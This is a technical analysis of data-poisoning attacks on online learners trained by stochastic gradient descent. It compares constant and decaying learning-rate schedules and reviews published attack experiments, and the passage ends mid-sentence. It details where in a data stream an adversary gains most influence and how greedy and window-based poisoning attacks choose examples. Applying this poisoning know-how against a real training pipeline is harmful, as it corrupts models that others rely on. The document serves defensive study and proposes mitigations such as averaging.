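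At μ = 2, the attack on fast decay still targets the start of the stream, but fast decay no longer gives 40 poisoned examples the most weight. The ranking changes at a curvature of about 1.8. It also depends on the number of poisoned examples. At μ = 2, a single example can account for 2.8% of the model under fast decay and 1% under the other schedules, and ten examples can account for 13% against 9.6%. Fast decay falls behind only from about 25 examples upward. Its weights peak sharply at the very first examples and then level off, so a few poisoned examples can cover most of the peak, and any others must go in positions with ordinary weight.

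At μ = 4, cμ equals 1, so fast decay weights all the examples equally and the learner computes a plain average. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, solves a simple one-dimensional problem with the corresponding step size, 1/k.

An average is the wrong estimate if the quantity being estimated changes over time. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives the example of a grocery price that tends to rise slowly, where newer prices are more useful for estimating the current one. A constant rate gives newer prices more weight, so the estimate follows the price. The same weighting can also let an adversary mislead the learner quickly. At μ = 4, an adversary with the last 40 examples would control 55% of the result.

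### Why the regulariser's curvature is not enough

Setting μ = λ = 0.4 and ignoring the data predicts the wrong place to attack under slow decay, although it would be convenient because the designer chooses λ and knows it exactly. With this setting, the first example would account for 0.89% of the final model and the last for only 0.20%, so an adversary with a budget of 40 should alter the first 40 examples. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks on the final model of a slow-decay learner instead concentrated on the end of the stream.

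Under slow decay, the first 40 and last 40 examples have equal weight at a curvature of about 0.54, and above that the last 40 have more. The data therefore need to add only about 0.14 to the regulariser's curvature to remove the discrepancy, and logistic loss can add up to 0.25 along a single feature. If the regulariser's curvature were 0.8, as the formula printed in Wang and Chaudhuri's appendix implies, the first and last examples would have almost the same weight (0.39% and 0.40%), but the last 40 together would have 15% of the total weight and the first 40 would have 7%, even without any curvature from the data.

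Under the other two schedules, the effect of an attack depends much less on its position in the stream. This holds even when the loss is not a parabola, by the bounds that Hara and colleagues proved for losses with varying curvature. Suppose the curvature stays between 0.4 and 4, the first and last examples have gradients of the same length, and we compare the effects of removing each.

- Under the constant rate, removing the first example moves the final model at most 45% as far as removing the last.
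- Under fast decay, removing the first moves it at least as far as removing the last, and possibly 228 times as far.
- Under slow decay, removing the first may have almost no effect or may move the model 4.4 times as far as removing the last.

An adversary who knows only that the learner uses fast decay can therefore be fairly confident about where to attack in this stream, but has little idea how much effect the attack will have. If the learner uses slow decay, the adversary may not even know where to attack.

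### The place of an attack and the size of the harm

In this calculation, an attack at the start of the stream is weak evidence that the learner is vulnerable. Under fast decay, the best 40 positions are at the start for curvatures of both 1 and 2, but they have twice the weight available under the other schedules when the curvature is 1 and less when it is 2. Under the constant rate, the best positions are always at the end, but their share of the weight ranges from 8% to 55%. Where the best positions are depends on whether the weights rise or fall along the stream, while the harm depends on how steeply they rise or fall and how much weight the starting model keeps.

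The harm also depends on the constants in the schedule, since doubling every learning rate has the same effect on the weights as doubling the curvature. For Spambase, a spam classification dataset, Wang and Chaudhuri doubled the constant rate to 0.01 and the fast rate to 0.5/t, and left slow decay at 0.1/√t. At μ = 1, in a stream of 400, the most weight that 40 examples can have is then 33% under the constant rate, 29% under fast decay and 19% under slow decay. The constant rate is now the most exposed of the three, although it was the least exposed in the first MNIST calculation, which used the same curvature. A finding that one schedule is more vulnerable than another may therefore not hold for the same schedules with different constants.

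A fully-online adversary attacking the same learner would do best to alter the start of the stream instead of the end. Under the constant MNIST rate at μ = 1, the first 40 examples have an average share of 8.5% across all 400 models, while the last 40 have only 1%. The 8.5% is less than half of the 18% share that the same budget could have had in the final model by altering the last 40 examples.

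## What attacks on online learners found under each schedule

Position weights predict where an adversary should attack and how much influence it can gain there. Published attacks can test these predictions, but nearly all the evidence about schedules comes from one set of experiments by Wang and Chaudhuri.

### The 2018 experiments

Wang and Chaudhuri used four datasets: the MNIST digits, the Spambase emails, Fashion-MNIST, and a synthetic set of points drawn from two round clusters in a plane. Fashion-MNIST consists of small clothing images, and the classifier had to tell sandals from boots. The learner, regulariser and stream length were the same as for MNIST, and each accuracy figure is an average over 8 runs.

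The adversary wants the classifier to be wrong as often as possible. The error rate is hard to maximize directly because a small change to one training example usually leaves it the same. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore replace it with the logistic loss on 200 validation examples, which changes smoothly. Even then, a search for higher loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label. To avoid this, they reverse all the validation labels and search for training examples that make the model fit the reversed set, a method they call label inversion. For example, a classifier that labels every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1 would fit the reversed set perfectly.

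The search changes only the features of the training examples, not their labels. This does not limit the adversary, because an example with features x and label y produces the same update as one with features −x and the opposite label.

The adversary has to decide which examples to change. The Incremental attack is greedy. It calculates how strongly a change to each example in the stream would affect the adversary's objective, slightly changes the example with the largest effect, and repeats until it has altered K different examples or stops making progress. The Interval attack slides a window of K consecutive examples along the stream, optimises all the examples in the window at each position, and keeps the best result.

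The third attack, Teach-and-Reinforce, fixes in advance which positions in the stream to poison. It uses a fraction α of the budget on the first examples, to teach the learner a bad classifier, and spaces the rest evenly over the remaining stream so that the effect does not fade. Wang and Chaudhuri tried α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept whichever worked best.

Two simpler attacks served as baselines. One creates poisoned examples with a method designed for offline learners and puts them in random positions in the stream. The other flips the labels of K examples at the start, at the end or at random, whichever does the most damage. Neither matched the best of the three online attacks. Of those three, Incremental and Interval were the most effective against the final model, while Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective when the attack was judged on every model along the stream. The online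 attacks worked well on every dataset except the synthetic one.

All three online attacks were more effective under fast decay than under the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri plot test accuracy against the fraction of altered examples but do not quantify the difference in the text.

### Which positions the attacks chose

Wang and Chaudhuri also recorded where in the stream the altered examples fell. For Teach-and-Reinforce, the table gives the most frequent value of α.

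| Schedule | Adversary's target | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Fast decay | All models | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Constant | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Slow decay | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 0 or 0.75 |

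Entries have two values where results differed between datasets. On the synthetic data and Spambase, the Incremental attack on all models concentrated its alterations at the start, and the usual α was 0.75. On the two image datasets, the Incremental attack spread them more widely, and the usual α was 0.25 under the constant rate and 0 under slow decay.

"Start" and "End" are rough descriptions. For the Interval attack, they refer to windows of 40 examples on the image datasets, 80 on Spambase and 160 on the synthetic data, so a "Start" window covers 40% of the synthetic stream.

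### How well the position weights fit

For attacks on the final model, all nine entries agree with the position weights calculated from the MNIST learning rates at a curvature of 1. Teach-and-Reinforce provides a check beyond comparing the start with the end. Under fast decay, a budget of 40 accounts for about 36% of the final model with α = 0.75 but only 12% with α = 0. Under the constant rate, it accounts for about 4% with α = 0.75 and 8% with α = 0. These percentages favor α = 0.75 under fast decay and α = 0 under the constant rate, and the attack used those values.

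This agreement is partly built in, because the attacks find the most sensitive examples using the same product of factors that gives the position weights, except that the curvature can vary. The agreement therefore shows that a fixed curvature adequately approximates the changing curvature of logistic loss, but it is not independent evidence of how much harm an attack does.

When an attack is judged on all 400 models, an example's influence is its average share across them. Under the constant MNIST rate at a curvature of 1, this average falls steadily but slowly along the stream, and the example at the halfway point still has 73% of the influence of the first. The best window of consecutive examples is therefore at the start, but an attack that can pick scattered positions loses little by choosing later ones. This fits the Interval and Incremental results on the image datasets.

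The differences between datasets fit less well. The average share falls more steeply when curvature is low, and the synthetic data have only two features, which limits the curvature to 0.9 even with the regulariser included, so an attack concentrated at the start is unsurprising for those data. But Wang and Chaudhuri also found the alterations concentrated at the start for Spambase. They used a constant rate twice as high for that dataset, which should have made the average share flatter than on MNIST unless the curvature was much lower.

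The weights explain the Teach-and-Reinforce results on the image datasets least well. Under slow decay, the altered examples' share of the weight, averaged over the 400 models, is about 20% with α = 0.75 and 10% with α = 0. Judging by the weights alone, 0.75 should be the better choice, but the attack most often used 0.

A likely reason is that pushing a model further helps the adversary less and less once the model is already wrong. With α = 0.75, the altered examples make up 62% of the model after 30 steps, probably more than the adversary needs, but only 3% of the final model. Spreading the budget evenly gives the adversary less total influence but maintains it throughout the stream. The position weights measure how far an adversary can move a model, but not how it should divide that movement among 400 models.

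Wang and Chaudhuri also conclude that an adversary can damage the final model more easily than the whole sequence of models. The weights of the training examples support this for the constant rate, but it may not hold for fast decay, the schedule they found most vulnerable. Under fast decay, the first 40 examples have 38% of the weight in the final model but an average of 48% over the stream, because their share is largest early on and then fades slowly.

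### Why fast decay did worst

Wang and Chaudhuri conjectured that attacks did more harm under fast decay because the learner depended on a few initial points, but they ran no experiment to separate this from other explanations. The positions of the attacks support the conjecture. The greater harm is harder to interpret because the three learners differed in more than how quickly their rates fell.

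The schedules differed in the size of their steps. On MNIST, the first step under fast decay has a rate of 0.25, which is 50 times the constant rate and 2.5 times the first rate under slow decay. That rate depends on the constant c in the rule c/t, and a different c would have changed the result. With c = 1 and a curvature of 1, for instance, 40 altered examples would have determined only 10% of the final model, compared with 18% under the constant rate. A test of the conjecture would keep the 1/t rule and vary c, but Wang and Chaudhuri used only one value of c per dataset.

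Total movement also differed between the schedules. To remove this difference, a calculation can rescale the two decaying schedules so that their rates add up to 2.0, the total under the constant schedule. At a curvature of 1, the best 40 examples then account for 37% of the final model under fast decay, 18% under the constant rate and 12% under slow decay. Unequal totals therefore don't explain the gap at that curvature. At a curvature of 2, however, the share is 24% under fast decay and 33% under the constant rate, so the ranking still depends on the data.

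These calculations assume a quadratic loss, where an honest example produces a larger gradient the further the model is from the minimum. With logistic loss, the gradient is never longer than the feature vector x, so once the model is confidently wrong, each honest example produces a gradient of roughly the same limited size, however wrong the model is. An adversary who gets the model into this state early can therefore do more lasting harm than the position weights suggest.

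Fast decay makes recovery from such an attack especially slow. The first 40 steps account for 65% of the summed learning rate, leaving 35% for the 360 clean examples that follow. The regulariser also shrinks the weights in proportion to their size, but it removes only about 20% of the displacement over those 360 steps. By contrast, under a constant rate the last 40 steps account for 10% of the summed rate.

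The 65% figure is the same for every value of c, so this part of the harm would come from the 1/t rule itself, which favours the conjecture. The constant still matters, because with a small enough c the adversary could never make the model confidently wrong in the first place.

Differences in clean accuracy are another possible cause. Wang and Chaudhuri required only that every learner exceed 90% without an attack, so one could start at 91% and another at 98%, and the first would have less margin to lose. An attack that moves both models equally far could then lower their accuracy by quite different amounts. A comparison of schedules would need to match the learners' clean accuracy, or at least measure how much accuracy each one lost.

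The search may also work better under fast decay. At a curvature of 1, the first example has about 97 times the weight of the last, so a greedy search has an obvious place to start. Under the constant rate, the heaviest example has only about 7 times the weight of the lightest. Wang and Chaudhuri report that the Incremental attack suffers from local optima, where no small change helps although a better attack exists elsewhere. Such failures could make the other schedules look safer than they are. But ease of search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Interval attack also did more harm under fast decay, and it tries windows along the whole stream instead of relying on a greedy search to find the right place.

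The experiments also do not show how the ranking changes for nonlinear models, or for longer streams, where slow decay and the constant rate are no longer similar.

### Later attacks and the all-seeing adversary

Three later studies of attacks on online learners all use constant learning rates, so none repeats the comparison of schedules. They are Wang and colleagues' 2019 study of defenses, a study by Zhang and colleagues, and *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) by Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti. The claim that fast decay makes learners more vulnerable therefore still rests on the 2018 experiments.

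The later work is more informative about the assumption that the adversary can see the whole stream in advance. This assumption matters most under fast decay. Without it, an adversary who alters the first 40 examples has to allow for 360 honest ones it has not seen, whereas one who controls the last 40 needs to know only when the stream will end, because no honest examples follow its first alteration. If lack of foresight weakens early attacks, some of the vulnerability found under fast decay would disappear against a more realistic adversary.

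Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse an adversary does without knowing the future data. Each step adds a penalty for altering the data and for any distance between the model and the adversary's target. In their synthetic experiment, where the learner sorts points into two clusters, the total penalty was 3,643 without an attack. It fell to 1,256 for an adversary that knew the whole stream, and to 1,265 and 1,267 for two that did not, a difference of less than 1%.

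On seven of ten real data streams, the planning attack could look 80 steps ahead, and it matched the adversary that knew the future data. On the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and it did worse. Both attacks that did not know the future data received 1,000 clean examples before they began. An adversary attacking the start of a stream under a fast-decay schedule might have no such sample, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that schedule.

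They also prove that lack of foresight raises the adversary's cost by at most a multiple of ε, the error in its estimate of the data distribution. The bound is loose. In their experiments, each step counts 1% less than the one before. With that discount, the bound is smaller than the largest possible total cost only when ε is about 0.01 or less, and ε can be as large as 2. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem is that an adversary doesn't need foresight.

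In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, the attacks on real data follow the same pattern as the 2018 attacks on all models. The adversary accepts heavy losses during roughly the first 50 steps to drive the model towards its target, and benefits afterwards. This happens under a constant learning rate, so an early attack does not by itself indicate a decaying schedule. An adversary who benefits from every bad model already has reason to act early, and discounting later steps strengthens that reason.

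Margiotta and colleagues call the adversary that knows the whole data stream idealised, because this knowledge in effect turns an online problem into an offline one. In their analysis, a "teacher" model supplies the true labels and a "student" model learns from them. Once the student has converged on clean data, an adversary starts shifting the labels towards those of a target model. Larger shifts incur a larger penalty, weighted by a number C.

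For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best attack leaves the model a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the teacher to the target. If the adversary wants to reverse every label, accuracy falls abruptly from 100% to 0% when C drops below 1, because the student is then more than halfway to the target. The learning rate does not appear in this formula because the adversary alters every example, so the altered data carries all the weight however the schedule distributes weight across positions. The schedule matters when the adversary can alter only part of the stream.

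The learning rate matters for planning the attack. Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy adversary, who looks only one training step ahead, can do nearly as well as one who sees the whole stream. Zhang and colleagues had found greedy attacks almost useless. In their experiment, the greedy attack reduced the attacker's cost only to 3,372, from 3,643 with no attack. Their greedy attacker minimises only the immediate cost, whereas Margiotta and colleagues multiply the harm after the next step by a large factor to account for how long the effect will last. In the linear analysis, this factor is D/η, where D is the number of inputs and η is the learning rate.

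The average curvature μ in this model is 1/D, so the memory from the position weights, 1/(ημ), equals D/η. An adversary that knows the learner's memory can therefore use one number in place of most of its own knowledge of the future. Under a decaying schedule the memory changes at each step, so the adversary would have to keep adjusting the factor. Margiotta and colleagues did not study that case.

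Based on the 2018 finding about positions, Wang and colleagues placed all their poisoned examples at the end of the stream when attacking the final model. In one additional experiment, they varied the size of the constant rate. Strict filters had slowed the attack, but raising the rate to 1 let the adversary get close to its target despite them. This confirms that larger steps speed up poisoning, but it doesn't show how the steps should change over time.

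They also show that the effect of an attack can depend greatly on the data, even when the schedule stays the same. In two theoretical examples, the learner has a constant learning rate of 1 and the adversary may add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. When the input is a single number whose sign gives the label, the adversary can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. When there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one of them, the adversary can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

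The second example is an extreme case of rare features. Each clean input corrects only one of the 10,000 weights, while a poisoned input can push all of them slightly in the wrong direction. The poison's effect therefore lasts for thousands of examples, even though the learning rate never falls.

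## What each schedule does to convergence

Designers usually choose a learning-rate schedule to train an accurate model on clean data, without considering poisoning. In the quadratic model, they mostly don't have to give up accuracy to resist poisoning, because the same position weights determine both how much an adversary can influence the final model and how much random noise reaches it.

### The Robbins-Monro conditions

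*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) began the theory of decaying rates. It introduced a method for finding the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a chosen target, for example the dose to which half of all subjects respond. Each trial gives only a noisy response. After trial n, the method moves x by η_n times the gap between the target and the observed response. Online gradient descent is the same method with the gradient as the response and zero as the target, since the average gradient is zero at the minimum of the loss.

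Robbins and Monro proved that, for bounded responses that increase on average with x, the method converges to the right level from any starting point if

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … = ∞ and η_1² + η_2² + η_3² + … < ∞.

(They state the condition on the left in another form, which is equivalent when all rates are positive.)

If the learning rates η_n have an infinite sum, the influence of the starting point can fade to zero. Each step adds noise with a variance proportional to η_n², so if the squares have a finite sum, the total variance of the noise still to come shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

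| Schedule | Sum of rates | Sum of squared rates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Infinite | Infinite |
| Slow decay | Infinite | Infinite |
| Fast decay | Infinite | Finite |

Only fast decay meets both conditions. Slow decay narrowly fails the condition on the squares, because its squared rates fall as 1/t and their sum grows as the logarithm of T. It still converges for strongly convex losses, those whose average curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere. Bach and Moulines prove that the average squared error for these losses goes to zero under any rate C/t^α with 0 < α ≤ 1. The condition on the squares is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this kind of convergence.

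Both conditions describe an endless stream and provide little information about a short one. With the rates Wang and Chaudhuri used on MNIST, the squared rates over 400 steps add up to 0.10 under fast decay, the only schedule that meets both conditions, compared with 0.07 under slow decay and 0.01 under the constant rate. Robbins and Monro did not claim that their method was efficient.

### Two sources of error

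To see how fast each schedule converges, suppose that the honest examples scatter independently around a true value θ with variance σ². The final model is a weighted average of w_0 and the examples, so its expected squared error is

a_0²(w_0 − θ)² + σ²(a_1² + a_2² + … + a_T²).

The left-hand term is the remaining error from the starting model, and the rest is noise. Two examples with weights of 0.5 each give noise of 0.5σ², while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82σ². Uneven weights also help an adversary who can alter one of the two examples, since altering the heavier one gives them control of 90% of the model instead of 50%.

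Putting in the position weights for each schedule gives these approximate results for a long stream.

| Schedule | Squared share left to w_0 | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | e^(−2ημT) | ημσ²/2 |
| Slow decay | e^(−4η_0μ√T) | η_0μσ²/(2√T) |
| Fast decay, 2cμ > 1 | Order T^(−2cμ) | c²μ²σ²/((2cμ − 1)T) |
| Fast decay, 2cμ < 1 | Order T^(−2cμ) | Order T^(−2cμ) |

With a constant rate, the effect of w_0 fades quickly, but the model then stops improving. Its noise equals that of a plain average of 2/(ημ) examples, so with ημ = 0.01 the learner never does better than an average of 200 examples, even after a million. Averaging the successive models can remove this limit. *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (Bach and Moulines, 2013) proves this for least-squares regression.

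Under slow decay, the noise keeps falling toward zero, but only as 1/√T. With η_0μ = 0.1, a stream of 10,000 examples gives about the same accuracy as a plain average of 2,000, and a stream of a million gives about the same accuracy as an average of 20,000.

The threshold for fast decay comes from a race between erasing old error and adding new noise. If E_t is the expected squared error after t examples, one step gives

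E_t = (1 − cμ/t)²E_{t−1} + c²μ²σ²/t².

Suppose the error approaches Q/t for some constant Q. Each step then removes about 2cμQ/t² and adds c²μ²σ²/t². The net reduction has to be Q/t², because Q/t falls by that much from one step to the next. This gives Q(2cμ − 1) = c²μ²σ², which has a positive solution only if 2cμ > 1. If 2cμ < 1, old error shrinks more slowly than 1/t, and the total error falls only as T^(−2cμ). If 2cμ = 1, it falls as (ln T)/T.

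Nemirovski and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for every strongly convex loss. If the expected squared length of the gradient is at most M² and cμ exceeds one half, the expected squared distance to the minimum after t steps is at most 1/t times the larger of c²M²/(2cμ − 1) and the initial squared distance. The bound is tight up to a constant factor for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise. *Online Learning as Stochastic Approximation of Regularization Paths* (2011) describes the same change of behaviour at one half as a phase transition.

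According to *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014), the best error achievable in general is of order 1/(μT) for strongly convex losses and 1/√T for other convex losses. A well-tuned fast schedule achieves the better of these rates, which is why it appeals to theorists.

### When the constant is too small

Under fast decay, the thresholds for convergence and for poisoning are close together. cμ must be above ½ to converge at the best rate, and above 1 to keep early examples from outweighing late ones. Any constant too small to converge at the best rate therefore also lets early examples outweigh late ones.

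When cμ is between ½ and 1, early examples get more weight than later ones, but the error still falls as 1/T. The imbalance can be mild. At cμ = 0.75, the first tenth of the stream gets about 18% of the weight, and the noise is 12.5% above its minimum.

Below ½, convergence can be severely slowed. In the example from Nemirovski and colleagues, the designer mistakes a curvature of 0.2 for 1, and 1.4% of the initial error remains after a billion steps. Each further tenfold reduction in the error takes 100,000 times as many steps, so reaching 0.1% would take nearly 500 trillion.

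Bach and Moulines reach the same conclusion with looser numbers. For a learning rate of C/t, their general bound gives 1/T convergence only if Cμ exceeds 2, and a second bound, for losses with bounded gradients, lowers this threshold to 1. Both are upper bounds on the error, so they don't contradict the exact threshold of ½ for the quadratic. Bach and Moulines also tested the loss ½θ² with standard Gaussian noise, averaging over 100 runs for each of C = 1/5, 1 and 5. The curvature is 1, so C = 1/5 gives Cμ = 0.2. With that constant and a learning rate of C/t, convergence was very slow and clearly worse than 1/T.

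The fast schedule in Wang and Chaudhuri's MNIST experiment has c = 0.25, so it reaches the best rate only in directions where the curvature exceeds 2. In directions where only the regulariser supplies curvature, cμ is 0.1, and halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. The schedule that did worst against their attacks therefore probably converged slowly too. It could still have met their requirement of more than 90% clean accuracy, because w_0 was already a trained classifier.

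### Equal weights serve both goals

Suppose the starting model is to keep a given share a_0. The examples then have a total weight of 1 − a_0 between them, and their average weight is (1 − a_0)/T. The sum of squares separates into two parts:

a_1² + … + a_T² = (1 − a_0)²/T + (the sum of squared deviations from the average weight).

For a given starting model's share, a_0, equal weights minimise both the noise and the maximum effect of K altered examples. The noise is smallest when every deviation is zero, which makes the weights equal, and equal weights also minimise the sum of the K largest weights, at K(1 − a_0)/T. The schedule 1/(μ(t_0 + t)) produces equal weights, and its offset t_0 sets the starting model's share.

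The next table compares each of the three MNIST schedules with this optimum at a curvature of 1. Each optimum is for a schedule that leaves w_0 the same share as the MNIST schedule does.

| Schedule | Share left to w_0 | Noise | Least possible noise | Share of best 40 examples | Least possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 0.0025σ² | 0.0019σ² | 18% | 8.7% |
| Slow decay | 2% | 0.0030σ² | 0.0024σ² | 19% | 9.8% |
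| Fast decay | 18% | 0.0086σ² | 0.0017σ² | 38% | 8.2% |

Fast decay does worst on both counts, with about five times as much noise as necessary. Most of that noise comes from the first few examples, because the model moves a quarter of the way towards the first one.

That step makes an already good starting model worse. If w_0 was as accurate as a plain average of the 400 separate examples that trained it, its expected squared error was 0.0025σ². The fast schedule would then finish with about 0.0087σ², so in this model, training on 400 clean examples makes the error about three and a half times as large. The harm to the real classifiers may have been smaller, since a shift in the weights reduces accuracy only when it changes some predictions.

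Noise also limits an adversary directly. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the K largest weights add up to at most

√(K(a_1² + … + a_T²)).

For the MNIST schedules, this limit means that 40 examples can account for at most 31% of the model under the constant rate and 59% under fast decay. Their actual shares are 18% and 38%, so the limit is loose, but it shows that any fixed number of altered examples eventually loses its influence if the noise goes to zero as the stream grows.

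Under slow decay, an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the stream can gain influence as the stream grows. With η_0μ = 0.1, the last 1% of the examples have about 10% of the weight in a stream of 10,000, 63% in a stream of a million, and more than 99.99% in a stream of 100 million. Over the same range, the noise on clean data falls by a factor of 100, so a learner can become steadily more accurate on clean data while an adversary with the last 1% of the examples gains almost complete control of it. Under fast decay with cμ = 1, an adversary with 1% of the examples never has more than 1% of the weight.

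### Too large or too small

Equal weights require c = 1/μ, so a designer who has to guess μ will set c too high or too low. The quadratic model gives the effect of each error in a stream of 10,000 examples. The noise is a multiple of σ²/T, the noise of a plain average.

| cμ | Share left to w_0 | Noise | Share of best 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 31 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 25 | 26% |
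| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.6 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.3 | 10% |

A constant that is too small or too large increases both the noise and the adversary's share, but one that is too small is far worse. At a tenth of the right value, noise is 31 times the minimum and more than a third of the starting model remains, whereas noise is 5.3 times the minimum at ten times the right value.

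The gap also widens as the stream gets longer. With a million examples, the noise at cμ = 0.1 is about 1,250 times the minimum, while at cμ = 10 it is still 5.3 times. *Convergence of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Algorithm* (2014) states that too small a constant worsens the rate of convergence, while too large a constant worsens only the constant factors in the bound. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time* (2017) finds the same trade-off and adds that the constant must be larger when the loss is flatter around the minimum.

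A large constant can drive the model away from the minimum early in training, which the table doesn't show. At cμ = 10, the first step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 9, and the next three multiply it by 4, 2.3 and 1.5. The model is then 126 times as far from the minimum as when it started, before later steps bring it back. In the test by Bach and Moulines, too large a constant raised the error to as much as 10^5. Their general bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the product of C and the steepest curvature. The factor disappears when the gradients are bounded, so logistic regression is less exposed to this problem than least squares.

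Keeping the first steps small avoids most of the overshoot. In *Note on Learning Rate Schedules for Stochastic Optimization*, Darken and Moody report that the 1/t schedule, which they call "running average", learned more slowly and found worse solutions than what they call "search-then-converge". The latter holds the rate nearly constant at first and later lets it fall as c/t. The equal-weight schedule 1/(μ(t_0 + t)) has the same shape, with the change at around step t_0. If the early steps are capped, a designer who is unsure of the curvature can therefore choose a fairly large c for both accuracy and safety.

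### Where accuracy and safety still conflict

The agreement between the two goals depends on knowing the curvature, which differs between directions. According to *Towards Faster Stochastic Gradient Search*, the whole model converges at the best rate only if c exceeds 1/(2μ), where μ is the smallest curvature in any direction. If the designer sets c to give equal weights in the flattest direction, a direction with ten times the curvature has cμ = 10, and the last tenth of the stream gets 65% of the weight there. An adversary who cares about the steeper direction can exploit that. Lowering c to protect it would slow convergence in the flattest direction and give the earliest examples more weight there than later ones.

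For losses with no useful lower limit on their curvature, Bach and Moulines' bound for C/t shrinks only as 1/ln T. That bound may be too pessimistic. When they tested the loss θ⁴, whose curvature vanishes at the minimum, with strong noise, C/t was the fastest of four schedules as long as they used the last model.

Theorists have mostly responded with schedules that require less knowledge of the curvature. Nemirovski and colleagues recommend rates proportional to 1/√t together with averaging. Choosing a rate ten times too large or too small then worsens their guarantee at most tenfold, however long the stream is. Attia and Koren (2025) show in *Learning Rate Annealing Improves* that schedules which lower the rate to zero along a polynomial curve tolerate a badly chosen initial rate even better, because their guarantee worsens less than proportionally to the error. Neither result is about poisoning,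 and a schedule that is robust to a wrong rate can still give a few examples a large weight.

When the true value changes over time, no choice of c can remove the conflict between averaging out noise and keeping up with the change. If the true value takes a small random step with standard deviation v before each example, the expected squared error under a constant rate is the sum of noise, about ημσ²/2, and lag behind the moving value, about v²/(2ημ). This sum is smallest when ημ = v/σ. If v is one hundredth of σ, the best ημ is 0.01 and the expected squared error is about 0.01σ². Equal weights over 10,000 examples would give about 0.33σ², 33 times as much.

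The more accurate learner, which uses a constant rate, is also much easier to poison. The last 69 examples have half the weight in its estimate, whereas they would have 0.7% under equal weights. Falsified recent records look much like a real change in the world, which the learner has to respond to quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri draw all their examples from one fixed distribution, so their experiments measure the danger of a constant rate but not its benefit.

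The remaining conflict is over how far to trust the starting model, w_0. If w_0 is as good as an average of 400 honest examples, the most accurate final estimate weights all 800 examples equally, so w_0 gets half the weight. Forty altered examples then carry 5% of the weight. Raising w_0's share to 60% lowers that to 4% and increases the expected squared error on clean data by only 4%. A little extra caution adds little error because the error changes slowly near the optimum, while the adversary's share falls in direct proportion to the weight left for the training examples.

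The drawbacks of a more cautious schedule grow quickly if w_0 is wrong or out of date. Wang and colleagues call a defence strong if no attack can reach the adversary's target, however many examples it uses. A schedule whose rates have a finite sum can meet that standard. If w_0 permanently keeps 90% of the weight, even an adversary who writes the entire stream cannot move the model more than 10% of D, the diameter of the feasible set. Honest data cannot move it any further either, and 90% of any error in w_0 stays in the model permanently.

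## Choosing a schedule and limiting the effect of any few examples

A designer training on untrusted data can work out much of the exposure before any data arrives, starting with who controls the order of the records. If the learner takes records as they come, anyone who can submit one also chooses roughly where in the stream it goes. If the learner stores the data and shuffles it, the adversary loses that choice and the schedule matters much less. The designer also needs to know whether people will use only the final model or every model produced during training, because the vulnerable positions differ.

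The designer next estimates the curvature. For logistic regression, the designer averages the matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ over a few hundred clean records at the starting model, adds the regulariser's λ along the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues. The smallest and largest give the range of μ. For a model too large for this, the designer can move the weights a short distance in one direction and divide the change in the gradient along that direction by the distance. The records must be clean, since an adversary who writes them could make the curvature look higher or lower than it is. Repeating the estimate on a trained model is worthwhile, because logistic loss flattens as predictions become confident.

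One backward loop computes the weight of every position. It starts with r = 1 and goes from the last example to the first. At each example, it records the weight a_t = η_t μ r, then multiplies r by 1 − η_t μ. The final r is the starting model's weight. The designer runs the loop for a low, a middle and a high value of μ, adds up the K largest weights each time, and compares the sum with K/T, the total weight of K examples in a plain average. The sum times the diameter of the feasible set is also an upper bound on how far the adversary can move the model.

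On the MNIST stream with fast decay and μ = 1, the 40 heaviest examples have 38% of the weight, compared with a K/T of 10%. A gap that large needs a remedy, and the right one depends on where the heavy positions are in the stream.

### Averaging the models

Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples. Their example is a learner that trains as usual but at step t uses the average of its models from steps t/2 to t. They conjectured that such methods would be less vulnerable to poisoning but left the question open.

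Averaging is much older than this proposal. Taking the mean of all the models is called Polyak-Ruppert averaging. Pesme and Flammarion (2020) explain in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* that it is appealing because, for smooth losses, it lets the same schedule converge at the best rate whether or not the loss is strongly convex.

The early models can make a full average less accurate because they are often far from the optimum. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, found a further problem with losses that have a kink at the minimum. The models can approach such a minimum from one side only, so their errors don't cancel. With a learning rate of c/t, the full average then converges more slowly than necessary by a factor of about log T. Averaging only the last fixed fraction of the models (suffix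 averaging) removes that factor. In experiments on clean data, *Simple and optimal high-probability bounds for strongly-convex stochastic gradient descent* (2019) favoured suffix averages and other unequally weighted averages over both the last model and the full average.

Starting a suffix average without storing every model requires knowing roughly when the stream will end. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012) avoids this requirement with a running average that gives more weight to later models.

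None of this work considers an adversary, but the position weights show what averaging does to one. Under a constant rate, example t has weight ημ(1 − ημ)^(s − t) in each model w_s from s = t onwards, and none in earlier models. Adding these up and dividing by T gives its weight in the full average:

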